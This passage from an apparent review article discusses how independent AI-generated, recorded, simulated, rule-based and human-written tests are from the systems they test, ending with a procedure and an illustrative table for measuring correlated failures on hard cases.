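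Measured differences between models may be a better guide to independence than the companies that made them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* selected groups of five models that differed most in how they put together answers to unrelated prompts. Under majority voting, these groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than random groups of similar ability. This result, too, concerns how models answer questions, not how they make test inputs.

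### When another model writes the tests

Sion and April compared test writers directly and registered their main analysis in advance. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote programs for three small services, such as a room-booking system, along with its own tests. Then Sonnet, in a new conversation, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each wrote more tests. Sion and April counted how many of 46 deliberately inserted faults each set of tests detected.

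Sonnet's original tests detected 85.1% of the faults, the tests it wrote in a new conversation detected 95.4%, and GPT-5.5's tests detected 85.1%. Thirteen faults were easier to detect with Sonnet's new tests than with GPT-5.5's, and none were easier to detect with GPT-5.5's. Starting a new conversation improved detection, but switching to another company's model did not, which fits the earlier finding that models test badly when they can see the faulty program.

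The study involved only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5 may have been worse at this task. GPT-5.5 also used far fewer tokens. More importantly, all of Sonnet's programs passed the hidden tests, and the inserted faults came from the researchers and two other models. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether Sonnet overlooks the kinds of mistakes it makes itself, which is where another model should help most.

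A new test writer also adds little if it produces much the same inputs. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that different models often give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues dispute the strength of that evidence. They point out that the 2025 paper includes no comparison with people, and they show that its similarity measure rates 20–32% of answers with different ideas as near-matches just because they respond to the same prompt.

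Yet when they asked each of 15 models from three companies for 50 metaphors about time, 80.5% of the responses compared time to a river. A tester who asked a second company's model for more metaphors would mostly get the same comparison. Changing the prompt may work better, since Schaeffer and colleagues found that it reliably increased the measured variety.

### Tests that don't come from a model

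**Field recordings** can contain things that a generator leaves out, such as the wipers missing from DeepRoad's rain scenes. Real material can also be harder to judge. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) had language models mark mathematical reasoning by real students and synthetic answers, and the models did substantially worse on the students' work. *FaultLens* (2026), which selects small sets of tests for generated programs, left out whole families of faults during selection and then tested on those families. Adding variety to the tests raised average coverage from 84.6% to 94.9%, but *FaultLens* concludes that variety can't replace faults taken from real incidents.

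Recordings cover only the conditions in which they were made. More footage from Udacity's cars on the same sunny days would still contain no rain. Rare events also take a long time to collect. If something appears in one recording in 10,000, a team needs about a million recordings to get 100 examples, and people must then label them.

Physics-based simulators avoid the learned preference for common scenes. An engineer can put an overturned lorry on a simulated road even if few pictures of one exist, and can detect a collision without a machine-learning model.

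But the simulator contains only what engineers built into it, so its tyres may not slip on simulated snow. Its artificial look can also change a model's errors, as it did with Chauffeur. Repainting the scenery with a diffusion model brings back the omissions of a learned generator. Building the roads, objects and behaviour takes the most effort. Running the tests takes less, and each drive by Baresi and colleagues took about 16 minutes.

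**Rules from a specification** don't depend on how often something appears in training data, and they can expose errors that two models share. Gorbett and colleagues gave both models pairs of opposite claims, such as that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, even if nobody knows which claim is right. On three of the datasets, after a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, this check caught 30–78% of the shared errors. It missed cases where both models consistently chose the wrong claim, just as an invariance test misses a consistent mistake.

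Rules that cover only the form of an input can produce shallow tests. *ExplainFuzz* (2026) compared a program that generates inputs from a grammar with a statistical model trained on that program's output. For XML documents, the statistical model produced on average 1,587 more distinct inputs that triggered a bug. Rules can also be incomplete or ambiguous because the specification is. Writing tests from the specification can expose some of these problems. In the study by Sion and April, when the model wrote tests before seeing the code, its output included at least one open question in 91% of runs, which somebody then has to answer. Some tests were also based on a misreading of the specification, but only 0.7–2.3% of those written in new conversations.

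Human testers can ask questions that models tend not to write. In the study by Gill and colleagues, the human-written questions were mostly harder than the model-written ones, and they also changed which model scored best. In the negation test, each group consisted of one question asked about four versions of a passage, and a model had to answer correctly for all four. Llama 3.3 came first of five models on the human-written groups, with 51.2%, and last on GPT-4-Turbo's, with 36.4%. Judging by the percentages, each set had only about 44 groups, so chance may account for part of the change.

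Using people is expensive even when a model generates the questions. Gill and colleagues paid $1,744 for 1,242 human answers to generated questions. For the expert test in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), students and a legal team wrote 1,084 questions, some of them in five workshops. A legal assistant and three specialists reviewed the questions, kept 1,042 and edited 93% of those. The best of 15 models answered 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for correctness when it had to write its own answer. Nobody compared these questions with generated ones, so it is unclear whether generated questions would have revealed the same weaknesses.

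People share blind spots too. The students who wrote the law questions in the workshops came from one faculty, and a single specialist reviewed most areas of law. Some people also hand the work to a language model. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 30–40% of crowd workers used one to produce text. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) warns that participants can now delegate an entire study to an AI agent. A team that pays for human-written tests to get independence should therefore find out how the testers wrote them.

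### Measuring shared failure on hard cases

A team can measure how much its own tests share the failures of the system they test. Ghanem's coincident-failure ratio requires planted faults. The following procedure uses hard cases instead and works with tests from any source.

1. Collect several hundred hard cases from incident reports, field recordings or specialists, and exclude any that either model learned from. Nobody should choose them by running the tested system or the generator. If the set contained only cases that the system fails, there would be no correlation to measure.
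2. Have at least two people label each case without seeing any model's answer, and recheck the cases that several models get wrong. Sort the cases into kinds, such as "cyclist partly hidden at night", before looking at the tests.
3. Run the tested system and mark its failures.
4. Prepare several test suites of equal size, for example from a related model, an unrelated model and a set of written rules. Keep the hard cases away from whoever makes them.
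5. For each suite, mark a case as missed if the suite contains no input of that kind, if the suite's validity filter rejects the case, or if its judge gives the case the wrong label. If the suite uses a metamorphic relation instead of a judge, have a person check that the transformation keeps the case's right answer.
6. Count the cases that the system fails and the suite misses. Let s be their share of all cases, p₁ the system's failure rate and p₂ the suite's miss rate. Rearranging the formula from Gorbett and colleagues gives

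r = (s − p₁p₂) / (√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))).

Suppose the system fails on 150 of 500 cases, and three suites give these invented results:

| | Related model | Unrelated model, equally good | Unrelated model, weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases the suite misses | 200 | 200 | 275 |
| System failures among them | 90 | 75 | 90 |
| Number expected if independent | 60 | 60 | 82.5 |
| Correlation r | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
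| Share of system failures missed | 60% | 50% | 60% |

The weaker unrelated model has the lowest correlation but misses as many failures as the related one. The choice of suite should therefore depend on the last row, while the correlation helps explain the result.

With 150 failures, each percentage in the last row has a margin of error of about eight points either way. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) found that published values of error consistency were often too noisy to distinguish one model from another. It recommends bootstrapping (recalculating the result on many random resamples of the cases) and simulating the comparison beforehand to find out how many cases it needs. The rates also don't apply to everyday use, because the cases were chosen for being hard.

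Some of the correlation will come from cases that are hard for every model. To estimate how much, the team can run several other systems on the same cases and compare the suites within groups of similar difficulty. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* makes a similar correction for wrong answers. For each pair of models, it uses the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question would match anyway.

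Finally, someone should read the shared failures one by one. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems. It found 172 of 3,000 items on which all four gave the same wrong answer, and sorted them by whether the models had wrongly said yes or wrongly said no. A test team can sort its own shared failures by what went wrong in step 5, to see whether it needs new inputs, a better filter or a better judge.
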